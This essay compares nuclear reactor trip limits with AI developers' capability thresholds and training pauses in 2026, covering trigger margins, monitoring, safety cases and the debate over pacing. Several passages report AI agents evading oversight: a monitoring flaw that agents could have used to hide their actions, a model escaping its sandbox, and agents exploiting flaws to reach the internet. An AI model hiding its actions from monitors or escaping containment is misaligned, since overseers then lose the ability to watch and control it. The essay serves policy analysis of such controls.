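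A monitor can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

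Nuclear plants guard against common-cause failures with a backup of a different design. For an AI agent, the backup could be a physical block on internet access, which works whether or not anyone can interpret the agent's reasoning.

### How far below the danger level?

The trip inequality leaves room for pressure to keep rising after the signal. Developers could leave similar room for an ability that grows while they test a model, decide what to do and stop. If the ability doubles at a steady rate, the trigger must be no higher than:

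trigger = harmful level × 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. If a pause takes two months to become effective, the trigger must be set at 2^(−2 ÷ 4), or about 71 percent, of the harmful level. If the harmful level were a task that takes a person 100 hours, the developer would have to begin the pause when models could complete tasks of about 71 hours.

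This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that serious harm begins at a particular task length. But the same calculation shows how much the result depends on the two inputs:

| Delay | Trigger if ability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if ability doubles every 2 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 92 percent of the harmful level | 85 percent |
| 2 months | 71 percent | 50 percent |
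| 4 months | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 6 months | 35 percent | 13 percent |

The delay includes the time between tests, because a model can pass the trigger just after one test and go undetected until the next. It also includes the time needed to interpret results. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 15 percent in the 25 days OpenAI needed to confirm that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI reduced this part of the delay by acting before it had a firm answer.

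A developer also needs to know how effectively it can stop. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares a plan to stop near a dangerous level to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the car may slow down more gradually than expected. Reactor technicians can measure how long the control rods take to fall, but AI researchers have to estimate the effect of a pause.

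Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This suggests that stopping one visible activity may do little if the research behind it continues.

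A mandatory wait before a company uses a new model for AI research would have more effect. In Lifland's estimates, a 14-day wait after every model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. All these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the requirement starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

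La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* likens Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait to a "control rod". A closer comparison is the AP1000's limit on how fast control rods can be withdrawn. The limit slows a rise in power, giving the trip more time to work, but does not shut the reactor down. A waiting period would similarly slow each round of AI research, so a developer could set its trigger closer to the harmful level.

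### From a test score to harm

Reactor engineers can test the link between a measurement and damage. Westinghouse checked the overtemperature trip against another calculation, but the trip still depends on a DNB formula derived from heated-rod experiments.

No AI threshold has this kind of support. The proposed cyber floor uses a simulated company network in which every attack starts from the same point of access. Anterola and colleagues consider it the best public substitute for the ability that cyber thresholds describe, but don't treat it as an estimate of success in real attacks.

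Even the amount of harm without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, about 30 times the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 across 859,532 complaints. The FBI figure covers only reported losses, while the global estimate includes spending on defence. An analyst who started from the wrong figure could make a large error before considering AI.

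AI trigger levels have the best chance of improving for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide data. Researchers could compare a model's test results with later incidents that involved it, and auditors could measure how many attempts its safeguards stop. This would not work for large biological attacks, which are too rare.

### What happens after a stop?

A reactor trip leaves the plant in a known state, with only decay heat to remove, but a developer that stops training still has its existing models, and its competitors can keep training theirs.

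80,000 Hours argues that each week of delay lets competitors win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reactor's owner has no right to raise a trip setpoint because another plant has. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could lead all of them to weaken their standards over time.

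In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He supports slower development, and he argued in his September essay that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responds to the concern about China by arguing that slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. But Lifland doubts that a slowdown in one country is enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, and so would probably require an international agreement.

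Much of this disagreement depends on how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. A pause among American companies could achieve a lot if a year or two is enough, but if it takes many years, a trigger that applies only to them would mostly change who builds dangerous AI first.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

Reactor suppliers and plant owners must by law report serious defects. AI companies have started to accept outside scrutiny, but much of it is voluntary. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to independent evaluation by METR.

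Amodei wants laws that require companies to disclose serious incidents and to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the idea but says the companies have so far not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also asks who would decide whether a company's risk report is good enough.

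Changes to thresholds need the same scrutiny. Hope Creek's owner had to submit evidence and get the NRC's approval before lowering a safety limit. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a relaxation of standards. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but what counts as a violation is still unclear.

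### Does the vocabulary mislead?

Supporters of applying the reactor method to AI argue that companies could adopt much of it now. In ratings by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. It would score 75 percent on governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, and 39 percent on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from other industries while methods of risk analysis are still under development. The scores cover written commitments, so they don't measure what a company does in practice.

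They also want AI companies to be stricter than older industries were, by including safety margins in their thresholds and specifying the safeguards in advance. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers learned gradually from accidents, but the first serious AI accident might be irreversible.

Khlaaf and West are more critical. They write mainly about military uses of AI, but many of their objections apply more widely. They argue that terms such as "safety case" suggest compliance with established standards that AI companies don't meet, and that the result may be only "a veneer of safety". For example, Google DeepMind's framework describes a target based on a safety case. Traditional safety engineers first set the target from an analysis of acceptable risk, then use the safety case to show that the system meets it.

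They also object to general tests of an AI model. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a trip limit is valid only for a plant with certain fuel, equipment and operating limits, whereas a general-purpose AI model has millions of users and no single purpose.

One reply is that a developer can assess a model for a particular form of release, such as use by approved customers only. Khlaaf and West accept assessments of specific uses and want AI systems to meet the standards that apply to other critical systems. They therefore object to borrowing the terms without the requirements. Stelling and colleagues likewise criticise the lack of a defined risk tolerance, arguing that stating one at least lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards.

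NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes Amodei's idea for a checkpoint, at which a model that reaches a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. Westover objects to a similar plan, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe or halt development. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors under commercial pressure might approve such a model anyway, which he calls a sort of "safetywashing".

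Setting the trigger lower would answer Westover's warning about late braking. His objection to the safety case is harder to answer, because auditors would still need to know what evidence would justify continuing. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because otherwise each company would be trusted to judge its own work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that nobody has settled what "pacing" means, so supporters and opponents often argue about different policies.

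The critics seem right that the AI companies' trigger levels should not have the authority of a reactor trip limit. Publishing the levels is still useful if the companies present them as judgements and say who made them and on what evidence.

### What led to the pauses of 2026?

Unlike reactor trips, the AI training pauses of 2026 mostly did not follow from a level that somebody had set in advance.

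| Pause | Length | What came before it | Did a published level trigger it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level | Partly |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | No |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks planned | A decision to require better security and alignment | Apparently not |

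The pause in August came closest to a trip, because the published Critical level was one reason for it. But *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also connects the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Since OpenAI gave both reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the test results alone would have led to a pause.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI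 Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different kind of incident, but still not to a test score.

It is normal for a nuclear plant to shut down because of a faulty safeguard, as Robinson did in 1991. But Robinson's technical specifications required that shutdown, whereas in September OpenAI decided for itself that the fault was serious enough to stop, and later that the repairs were good enough to continue.

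According to Amodei, Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident at the company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he described it as proactive. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. An incident elsewhere may still have influenced the decision, since Amodei's September essay gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

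Anthropic may also have been close to one of its own thresholds. According to UNN, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, and the threshold Anthropic had published earlier in the year was a doubling. But Amodei gave security and alignment as the main reasons for the delay.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the new one. But it notes that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October 26 filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. So the delay probably happened, but Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start training. A reactor's operator may also have to wait until safety equipment is ready, but the plant's licence specifies the equipment and the tests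 it must pass.
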